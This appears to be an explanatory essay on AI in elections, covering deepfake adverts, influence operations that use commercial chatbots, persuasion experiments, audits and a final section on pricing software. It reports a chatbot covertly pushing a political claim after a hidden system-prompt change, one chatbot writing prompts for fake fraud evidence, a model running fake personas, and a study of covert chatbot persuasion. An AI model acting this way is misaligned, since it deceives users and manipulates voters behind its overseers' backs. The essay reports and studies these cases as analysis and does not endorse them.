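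Much of campaigns' use of AI isn't manipulation. A campaign that generates a picture of a handshake instead of buying a stock photo deceives nobody about anything that matters. But an advert for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. PolitiFact describes six more AI videos mocking Talarico, from a group called Citizens for Sanity. In one, a lifelike Talarico appears to say that somebody helped him "reckon with my whiteness". Some viewers will take that as a joke and others as a real recording. Ridout thinks false claims may influence even voters who can tell that a video is fake.

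US law leaves most decisions about using AI in political adverts to the campaigns. The law firm Wiley's briefing *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) notes that federal law does not yet regulate these adverts, while more than 30 states have passed laws on them, most commonly requiring disclaimers.

Chatbots could bring developers a larger share of campaign budgets, because the campaign uses the model in every conversation instead of once per advert. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. Developers and candidates may share an interest in preventing these errors, except the ones that win votes.

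### Foreign states

A government that interferes in a foreign election may want a friendlier winner, or only a more divided rival. It can pay from its intelligence budget and doesn't need to make money from the interference.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. Legitimate outlets published some of the articles. OpenAI, which had unwittingly supplied the operation, stopped it.

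Russian operations rely more on volume. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), networks of pro-Kremlin outlets already churned out articles before generative AI, and at least one site has since used AI to increase its output. Such operations can run without a commercial AI supplier. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3. Meta earned nothing from this use and could not stop it by closing an account.

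*AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) relies on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors, as does almost all research on the subject. These reports are good evidence that operations exist but not of how many there are, because a developer can report only the users it catches and can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer.

### Influence for hire

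Some companies sell influence operations, meaning organised and usually concealed campaigns to shape public opinion or behaviour. The best-known is an Israeli group that journalists called Team Jorge. In 2022, reporters posing as clients filmed its leader, Tal Hanan, for a project coordinated by Forbidden Stories, a journalism non-profit. He told them the group had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns, showed them software that controlled about 30,000 fake online profiles, and quoted between €6 million and €15 million to interfere in an election. Hanan denied wrongdoing when the story came out. He may have exaggerated his record to win business, but his prices suggest what he thought clients would pay.

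AI developers have since found similar firms among their own users:

- In May 2024 OpenAI said it had banned accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company, which had used its models to write articles and comments about the war in Gaza and, to a lesser extent, the Indian election. The *New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the Gaza campaign. The ministry denied involvement.
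- In June 2025 OpenAI linked a stream of short comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Manila.
- In April 2025 Anthropic described an unnamed commercial operation that used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake political personas for clients with different agendas. Claude wrote their comments and also decided when each should like, share or reply to real people's posts.

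Anthropic found that this last operation had reached tens of thousands of real accounts, though no post went viral. OpenAI likewise saw little sign that STOIC had attracted a genuine audience. A client may pay for a campaign that doesn't work, so the question of who pays is separate from *Can AI decide the outcome of an election?*

The AI developer gets little of the money that clients spend on election manipulation. Suppose an influence firm charges a client $2 million and spends $50,000 of it on access to a model. The firm might be willing to pay ten times as much for access, but it hides what it is doing, so the developer charges the ordinary price. Banning the firm would cost the developer $50,000 in sales, which is trivial to a company that earns billions, so the developer has little reason to deliberately sell AI for election manipulation.

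The developer also has little financial reason to look for such firms. If an investigator costs $200,000 a year and finds two of them, the developer spends $200,000 and also loses $100,000 of revenue. Developers do pay for investigators, so they must expect some other benefit, such as a better reputation, less pressure from legislators or the satisfaction of doing the right thing. The usual danger is that a developer will spend too little on safeguards, rather than seek out buyers who want to deceive voters.

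### Owners with views of their own

A chatbot's owner can use it to influence people without paying anyone else for that influence. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about other things, including a baseball player's salary. In some replies, Grok wrote that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims. Earlier that year, a South African court had dismissed the idea of a white genocide as imaginary.

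The next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain the motive.

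This establishes fairly well how it happened, since a misplaced instruction would explain why the claim appeared in conversations about baseball, but it doesn't show who wanted the change. There is no public evidence that Musk ordered it, and a chatbot's statements about its own instructions are weak evidence because chatbots often invent explanations. Nobody outside xAI has been able to check the company's account.

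*Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024) describes an earlier episode that, by contrast, looks like an ordinary mistake. An error about ballot deadlines led Grok to give users the false information that Kamala Harris could not replace Joe Biden at the top of the Democratic ticket. After five states' chief election officials complained, X began sending people with election questions to a government website.

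The South African episode was bad for business. No customer had asked for the instruction, and it was so clumsy that people noticed within hours. A subtler instruction, such as one to describe one party's policies a little more warmly, might go unnoticed for months. An owner who cared more about the election than about profit could accept losing some subscribers, much as rich people accept losses on newspapers. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and the revenue from a few lost subscribers would be small by comparison.

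### What safeguards cost and what they earn

Safeguards cost developers some sales to honest customers as well as dishonest ones. A ban on all campaign work, for example, excludes a candidate who wants help with a leaflet. Anthropic had roughly this kind of ban until 2025, when it narrowed it to uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, saying it wanted to allow legitimate political discussion and research. The narrower ban lets the company serve more customers but is harder to enforce, because the company has to work out what a text is for.

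A visible watermark warns voters that an image is artificial, but it annoys customers who want a clean picture for a birthday card. When Google launched a new image model in November 2025, it kept the visible watermark for users of its free and cheaper plans and removed it for subscribers to its most expensive one. It left an invisible watermark in every image, which only software can detect.

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how well such safeguards worked. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers. The researchers first posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories, using material from the social media accounts of real election deniers, and put false claims to six chatbots. All six disputed every claim, even under repeated pressure, although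 Norden had expected them to give in.

Their details were less reliable. Half the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig a result, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The researchers then asked the chatbots to write a hundred prompts for producing fake evidence of fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them after noting that its rules did not list election disinformation among disallowed activities. Every image, video or audio tool that the researchers tried produced at least some convincing fakes, including a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots, most of the chatbots failed to recognise them as fake, even some that they had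 made themselves.

By October, some results had improved and others had worsened. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the image tests on six generators and found real improvement at only one company. Ahmed identified it as OpenAI, because ChatGPT now answered requests for fake evidence of fraud with cartoons. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the order's text was garbled.

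A test published a few days later suggests OpenAI's improvement is narrower than it looked. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center had asked mainly for fake evidence about how elections are run, and a system can refuse to draw stuffed ballot boxes but still draw a candidate doing something he never did. OpenAI may also have changed its image generator between the two tests.

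Chatbots do much better at rejecting lies than at refusing to illustrate them. They also did well when NPR and NewsGuard tested them with 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories. Part of the reason may be commercial. Nearly every customer wants true answers, so making a chatbot more accurate improves the product for all of them. Refusing to make an image disappoints the person who asked for it and benefits voters who may never use the product. This is only a guess about motives, and there is also a technical explanation, since old conspiracy theories have many published rebuttals that a model can learn from.

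Regulation can force developers to add safeguards, but the safeguards also have to work together. Since August 2026, California has required large developers to put digital labels in AI-generated images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots didn't check for the labels. Norden pointed out that one company's tools can't necessarily read another's labels. A developer that made its labels easy for everyone to read would mostly help its competitors' users.

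Some work to protect elections also benefits AI developers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes the company offering its security tools to American makers of voting systems and briefing state election officials on them. This protects elections and also introduces OpenAI to people who buy security software. Politicians can also apply pressure. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026, recommending measures against deceptive election content. But companies can ignore a letter without penalty unless legislation might follow. In September, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) still found the safeguards of six popular models easy to bypass.

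### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in each category, and could release it only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4o a medium rating for persuasion, based on tests of whether the model's writing changed people's political opinions.

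In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It said it would instead deal with persuasion by forbidding the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for how its models behave, and investigating influence operations.

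There is a reasonable case for this. Persuasion is hard to separate from ordinary good writing, so it is hard to test whether a model is dangerous or just useful. The harm also depends on who uses the model and how they reach voters, which OpenAI can observe only after release, as its investigators did when they caught the Iranian journalists.

But they caught them only after real newspapers had printed some of the stories. The old framework could have blocked a model's release, while the new approach relies on finding each misuse in time. That is a particular weakness in elections, where a ban after the vote comes too late. The definition of severe harm also fits elections badly, because a stolen election might kill nobody and cause damage with no agreed monetary value.

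In the same revision, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm the change in risk, announce the decision and remain more protective than the rival. This resembles a conditional race to the bottom, but it is not evidence that competition caused the change on persuasion, which OpenAI explained on other grounds.

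### When the AI industry is the one paying

Developers and their investors also spend money on elections, and more than they are likely to earn from selling to influence firms. They do this mainly through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July 2026, according to figures from the non-profit OpenSecrets published by WYSU (2026), an Ohio public radio station.

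The largest of these political groups, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single, light set of national AI rules instead of separate state laws. Meta set up its own groups to support AI-friendly candidates in state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safety rules. Public First Action also opposes blocking state laws unless there is a serious federal replacement.

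None of this is election manipulation under the definition used here. American law allows companies and individuals to pay for political advertising, and a voter who is persuaded by an advert after learning who paid for it has not been deceived. Lobbying for lighter rules may be selfish or mistaken, but opponents can answer it in public.

The adverts don't always reveal what the money is for, though. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. Its adverts attacked his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, instead of his AI law. The cryptocurrency industry had already used the same approach in 2024, when its super PACs spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, mostly on adverts that did not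 mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost by under four points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so he might well have lost without the adverts. Even so, other senators could see that criticising the industry might lead it to spend against them too.

Counting how many of a group's candidates win is a poor way to measure its influence. A super PAC can improve its record by supporting people who are certain to win, and it can change how legislators vote without defeating anyone.

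Political donors may want favour as well as policy. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, while the federal government was deciding how to regulate AI. Brockman has said he supports policies that help American innovation. Such a gift is legal and may be entirely sincere. But AI developers have much more at stake in regulation than in any sale to a company like STOIC, because a rule that delayed a new model by a month could cost a developer far more than $25 million.

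### Does business need trusted elections?

Companies also have a reason to protect elections. They depend on courts that enforce contracts, on laws that don't change at a ruler's whim, and on customers who aren't fighting one another. An AI developer with data centres worth billions can't easily move them if a disputed election turns violent. If this interest is strong, we should expect firms to restrain themselves without being told to.

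After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, 147 Republican members of Congress still voted against accepting some states' presidential election results. The National Association of Manufacturers, normally an ally of the party, called on Vice President Mike Pence to consider removing Trump from office. Scores of large companies suspended political donations. Some, such as Google and Facebook, suspended all donations, while others suspended only those to the 147 objectors.

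Microsoft pledged to give the objectors nothing until after the 2022 elections, but other companies resumed donating much sooner. Toyota gave to dozens of objectors in early 2021, stopped that July after a public outcry, and started again the following year. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, counted more than $18 million in donations to objectors from 717 companies and trade groups in the first year after the attack. That total includes donations from firms that had never promised to stop.

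A company's ordinary political fund can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so keeping such a promise would mean withholding less than $1.5 million over a primary and a general election, even for a firm that supported all 147. But the firm risks losing access to people who write tax and trade laws, while its rivals keep theirs. Each company would rather leave protecting elections to the others. The pauses show that business has an interest in protecting elections, but also that a single firm's share of that interest can be too small to outweigh a fairly modest advantage.

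### When selling stops being worth it

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect on 10 October 2025, made political adverts expensive to sell. Each advert must carry a label showing who paid for it, how much, and which election or law it concerns. Platforms can target people using personal data only if those people have given separate, explicit consent, and they can't use sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion to build profiles. In the three months before a vote, they can't sell adverts about it to sponsors from outside the EU. A firm that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

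Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political adverts in the EU before the bloc's new rules on political advertising applied, and Meta followed in July 2025. Google said the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably, and that nobody had dependable data on every local election across the 27 countries. Meta called the requirements unworkable.

Both companies had an interest in making the rules look unreasonable. Still, the decision makes sense given their own figures, because political adverts are a small part of their sales and the fine is based on total sales. Suppose a platform earns $100 billion a year worldwide and makes $50 million in profit from European political adverts. Even a 1% annual chance of paying the maximum fine of $6 billion would cost it an average of $60 million a year, more than its profit from those adverts.

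So a large firm will give up election revenue when regulation makes it too risky to keep. The same is probably true of AI developers, for whom political customers are also a small market. But the EU regulation did not forbid political adverts, and the withdrawal removed honest ones along with misleading ones. The withdrawal hurts new parties most, because they have fewer other ways to reach voters. An operation such as STOIC's loses much less, because its fake accounts can post comments without buying adverts.

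## Can AI decide the outcome of an election?

To change who wins an election, AI has to reach enough voters and change enough of their votes to overturn the winner's margin. An influence operation that attracts few real readers, as STOIC's apparently did, is unlikely to change many votes. Chatbots have become very good at changing the minds of people who agree to talk with them about politics. Getting voters to have these conversations is much harder, which is easy to overlook when researchers pay people to take part.

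### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with a person or model that argued for it.

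The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average they raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, but the models raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

Speed seems to explain most of this. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI that had beaten them. The models still led these debaters by 4.1 points at full speed, but the lead vanished when the researchers limited the models to human length and speed.

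The slower models also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was. True and false claims seemed to work about equally well, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had misled them. A campaign would therefore gain little by telling its chatbot to lie, but it would lose few votes by not checking what the chatbot says.

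Even a model that is only as persuasive as a champion debater would be very useful to a campaign, because it can talk to a million voters at once. But most of the effect had faded at a follow-up five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

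All of this was overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly meant to change someone's view. In covert persuasion, a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things, as Grok did when it brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. A company that controls a popular chatbot could in principle try this on every user.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether chatbots could change the views of 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own chatbot service and gave people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used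 an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in an imagined vote on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
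| Plausible range for that shift in votes | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread. The covert shift in attitudes is only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift in votes isn't distinguishable at all.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to have one, since they were paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had such a conversation. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled the share. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

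Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Adjusting for the people who never received the argument doubles the effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue received more arguments but were no more persuaded. Both models were capable of persuasion, since they substantially changed people's views of basic income in a separate test with direct conversations. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a weak way to persuade. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words of argument, compared with 212 in an overt one.

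Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they used it as much as everyone else during the study. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but more users would then notice the bias.

This is the most realistic test so far, but it covers one low-profile policy. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. They would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, where most voters already know which party they prefer. But the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a determined company could also train its model to be more persuasive or steer its searches towards sources that support its position. Eight weeks is also a short time. A slight bias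 on dozens of issues over several years might add up to more, though outsiders would also have many more answers in which to detect it.

### Getting supporters to act and strangers to talk

A campaign can also win by getting more of its own supporters to vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

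The methods that changed the most minds differed from those that produced the most signatures. Factual information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but increased signing the least. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. A chatbot may therefore help raise turnout even if it changes nobody's mind. But the effect on turnout is probably much smaller than the effect on signing, because signing takes a minute and voting may require registering weeks ahead and then queueing.

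The participants in these experiments were also paid to listen. Real voters may resent being approached by a chatbot. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to judge a description of a campaign that wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether they would talk to a person or an AI chatbot, and in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and it lowered their opinion of the organisation behind it. Openly trying to persuade them had similar effects.

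The chatbot did worse on five of the six measures. The exception was willingness to take part, which matters most for reach. Using a chatbot may still hurt the campaign later, since people also said they would be more likely to avoid future contact from it. The descriptions disclosed that the campaigner was an AI, so a campaign that hid this would avoid these reactions until somebody found out.

Voters who seek election information from chatbots are still a minority, though estimates vary. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and twice as many had already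 received election details through an AI search summary. Most people want facts about elections rather than advice on how to vote. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for voting advice.

### How many votes?

The number of votes that a persuasion tool changes is roughly its effect on each person multiplied by the number of people it reaches. If a million people vote in a state and the winner leads by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, the loser needs just over 2,000 of the winner's voters to switch, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Real margins can be smaller. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by under a quarter of a point.

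Suppose the losing campaign had persuaded 1% of voters, or 10,000 people, to hold a full conversation with its chatbot shortly before the election. If the 21-point effect also applied to candidates, 2,100 of those people would have switched, barely enough to change the result. If only 0.1% of voters had taken part, 210 would have switched.

Now suppose that 30% of voters regularly use a chatbot whose owner covertly favours the loser. A 1-point effect on those 300,000 people is 3,000 votes, also enough to change the result. The 1-point figure already averages over users who never encounter the topic, so the total doesn't need to be reduced for them. But the plausible range runs from 4,800 votes lost to 11,100 gained, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the owner would have helped the loser.

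Covert persuasion has a far weaker effect on each person in this example, but it produces more votes because it reaches 30 times as many people. The owner of a popular chatbot can reach that many people through conversation, which few campaigns could do.

Both numbers are probably too high, because voters know more about candidates than about basic income, and people who agree to chat with a campaign's AI probably include many who already support the campaign. If the overt conversations took place months before the vote and their effect faded as it did in the debating experiments, only about 300 of the 2,100 switches would remain.

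Rival campaigns can use the same tools. If both campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and each reaches 10,000 people, the effects roughly cancel out. If one campaign reaches 10,000 and the other 8,000, the first gains only 420 switched votes. Covert persuasion by a chatbot's owner is harder to cancel out, because the candidate it works against may not know about it and probably doesn't own a chatbot.

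So AI persuasion could plausibly decide a very close election. In a race that close, so could a rainstorm or a confusing ballot paper.

### False information about voting

A lie about how to vote can stop people from voting without changing their opinions. For example, a voter who believes that the polls close at nine when they close at eight may arrive too late. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire were an attempt at this kind of deception. Keeping a voter at home has less effect than persuading them to switch sides, because it takes a vote from one candidate without giving it to the other. In the imagined state, the losing side would have to keep more than 4,000 of the winner's supporters from voting, without also deterring its own.

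People who want to spread lies about elections have many websites they could use. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted about 1,300 new web domains containing the word "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026. Many of these will be honest sites, so the count is better evidence of the opportunity for fraud than of fraud itself.

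Chatbots also misinform voters by accident. Bode and Groome describe tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, were mostly right, about 92 to 95% of the time. If each of the 8% of adults in the Pew survey had asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. Most of those mistakes wouldn't stop anyone from voting, and random mistakes hurt both sides. But accuracy was lower in Spanish, so the errors may not hurt both sides equally.

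Candidates have every reason to answer lies about themselves, but the R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* points out that nobody has the same incentive to answer lies about the voting process. Its example is a video from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, that appeared to show somebody destroying ballots. The institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government was right to rebut that video, but would leave disputes about politicians to public debate. Election officials have to do most of the work of rebutting lies about voting, and Bode and Groome report that communication between them and AI companies is poor.

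Fakes can also make people doubt things that are true. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he worries less about people believing fakes than about dishonest people dismissing real recordings as fake. A candidate filmed taking a bribe can now claim the video was made with AI. None of the persuasion experiments measures this harm.

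### Tampering with the count

AI might also help an attacker find flaws in voting machines or in the computers that add up their totals, and so change the result without persuading any voters. The main protection is to have every voter mark a paper ballot, or check one that a machine has printed, so that officials can count the votes by hand whatever has happened to the software.

Officials can catch a serious counting error by checking a random sample of paper ballots by hand. Suppose the machines report that one candidate won by 55% to 45%. In a random sample of 1,000 ballots, about 550 should be for that candidate. If the race had really been a tie, a sample at least that favourable would turn up less than once in a thousand tries. If the sample doesn't support the reported result, officials check more ballots, and if necessary all of them. Confirming a one-point win with the same confidence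 takes about a hundred times as many ballots as confirming a ten-point win, so a full hand count may be simpler in a close race.

An audit works only if officials have kept all the ballots safe, and it helps little if voters didn't look at what the machine printed for them. Attacks on the electoral roll need other defences, such as printed copies and provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked that the voter was eligible. Even a careful audit can't recover the vote of somebody who stayed at home because of a fake phone call, or detect that a lie changed somebody's mind, so deception could decide an election even if the votes were counted accurately.

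### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and President Trump claimed fraud. Crosscheck's *Trump's 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) reports that courts and auditors found no irregularities and that every certified audit confirmed the results. Crosscheck is a little-known journalism site, but its conclusion fits other early assessments. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful content online, found that the results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity.

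Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, reports that the federal interference many officials feared did not happen on Election Day. Experts told her that decisive margins helped. That makes 2026 a poor guide to close elections, because people have less reason to interfere with or dispute a result that a few thousand votes could not change.

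Two other findings are easy to misread as evidence that AI has little effect on elections. In Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan says that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1%. His question measured whether voters cared about AI as a political issue. A voter nudged towards a candidate by a chatbot would probably have named the economy or immigration. Chow (2026), *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that political groups favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. That spending paid for ordinary political advertising, so the finding is evidence about the power of the industry's money.

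None of these assessments measured how many votes AI changed. Nobody can rerun the election without AI, and an ordinary opinion poll can easily be wrong by three points, so it would not detect an effect of half a point. Researchers can see public posts but not most private conversations with chatbots. Bode and Groome's article appeared two weeks after the vote but reports on a meeting of researchers held a few days before the vote, so it describes what experts knew about the risks and doesn't cover how the election turned out.

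Some uses of AI may also still be secret. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) predicted that the most important ones in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later. It noted that Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to be neglecting digital methods but was relying heavily on online advertising and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data.

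Outsiders could look for covert persuasion by asking chatbots the same political questions every week and checking for sudden changes in their answers. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. The audits would have to run throughout the campaign, since the owner might have removed the instruction to persuade voters by the time the vote is over.

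### Paying for tools that may not work

Campaigns find it about as hard as researchers do to tell whether a tool changed any votes. A campaign that values victory at $500 million would pay $13 million for a system it believed would raise its chance of winning by 2.6 percentage points. But it couldn't tell from one election whether the system had done so. Everyone involved can take credit for a win, and the consultants can blame a loss on the economy or the candidate. A campaign could first test the tool on a random half of its target voters, but a consultant selling the tool has little reason to suggest that.

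Sellers gain from exaggerating. Tal Hanan of Team Jorge did not have to prove to his supposed clients that his group had changed any results. Sellers also benefit from campaigns' fear of their opponents. A campaign manager who doubts that a persuasion chatbot works may still buy one, because losing without it would look worse than wasting the money.

A developer that charges a fixed price or a fee for each conversation is paid whether or not its tool changes any votes. In the invented contract, the developer makes $4 million even if the consultancy's lies convince nobody. The public would then suffer much less than $40 million of damage, though people who discovered the deception might trust the next election less. Evidence that these tools work poorly should eventually lower what buyers will pay, but only if buyers trust the research more than the sales claims.

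When a chatbot's owner covertly tries to sway voters, no customer covers the cost. The owner risks losing users who notice, and the effort may not change any votes, so an owner without a political motive has little reason to try it.

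## Can pricing software end competition without an agreement?

A shop owner can see within weeks whether pricing software has raised profits, whereas a campaign can't easily tell whether a persuasion tool won it any votes. Some of the extra profit may come from better forecasts of demand. But if rivals' programs raise profits by keeping prices high in response to one another, that is tacit collusion, and shoppers pay more.

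### Why two sellers can be enough, and why they sometimes aren't

Suppose two shops sell the same good, which costs each of them 10 to supply. In every round, 100 buyers each want one and will pay up to 20. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge 20.

If both shops charge 20, each sells 50 and earns 500. But a shop that charges 19.99 gets all 100 buyers and earns 999. The other shop can then go to 19.98, and so on. Undercutting pays at any price above cost. At 12, for example, each shop earns 100, and one that drops to 11.99 earns 199. The cuts stop at about 10, where a lower price would lose money on every sale and a higher one would lose every customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and its striking result is that two sellers are enough to compete away the whole profit. (Real products differ a little,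 so a shop that raises its price keeps some customers, and the competitive price settles somewhat above cost.)

That reasoning assumes the shops compete only once. If they compete every round, each can hold its price at 20 for as long as the other does, and drop it to 10 permanently if the other ever undercuts. Undercutting then earns about 1,000 once and nothing afterwards, while holding the price earns 500 every round. Let *d* be the value now of one unit of profit in the next round. Holding the price is then worth 500 + 500*d* + 500*d*² + … = 500/(1 − *d*). This is at least 1,000 when *d* is at least one half, so high prices can last only if the shops value profit in the next round at least half as much as profit in this one.

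More sellers make the high price harder to sustain. With five shops, each earns 200 at the high price but could still take about 1,000 by undercutting, so *d* has to be at least 0.8. Slow reactions also make it harder. With two shops, if one needs two rounds to notice that the other has cut its price, the shop that cut earns 1,000 twice, so *d* has to be at least 0.71.

A round is therefore best understood as the time a rival takes to notice a price cut and respond. Software that checks prices every day makes rounds very short. A firm that values next year's profit 10% less than this year's values tomorrow's profit only about 0.03% less than today's, so with daily rounds *d* is far above one half.

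Under the same theory, competition can also last for ever. If each shop expects the other to charge 10, neither can do better than charging 10 itself. The theory shows that high prices are possible, but it doesn't predict which outcome the sellers will reach.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

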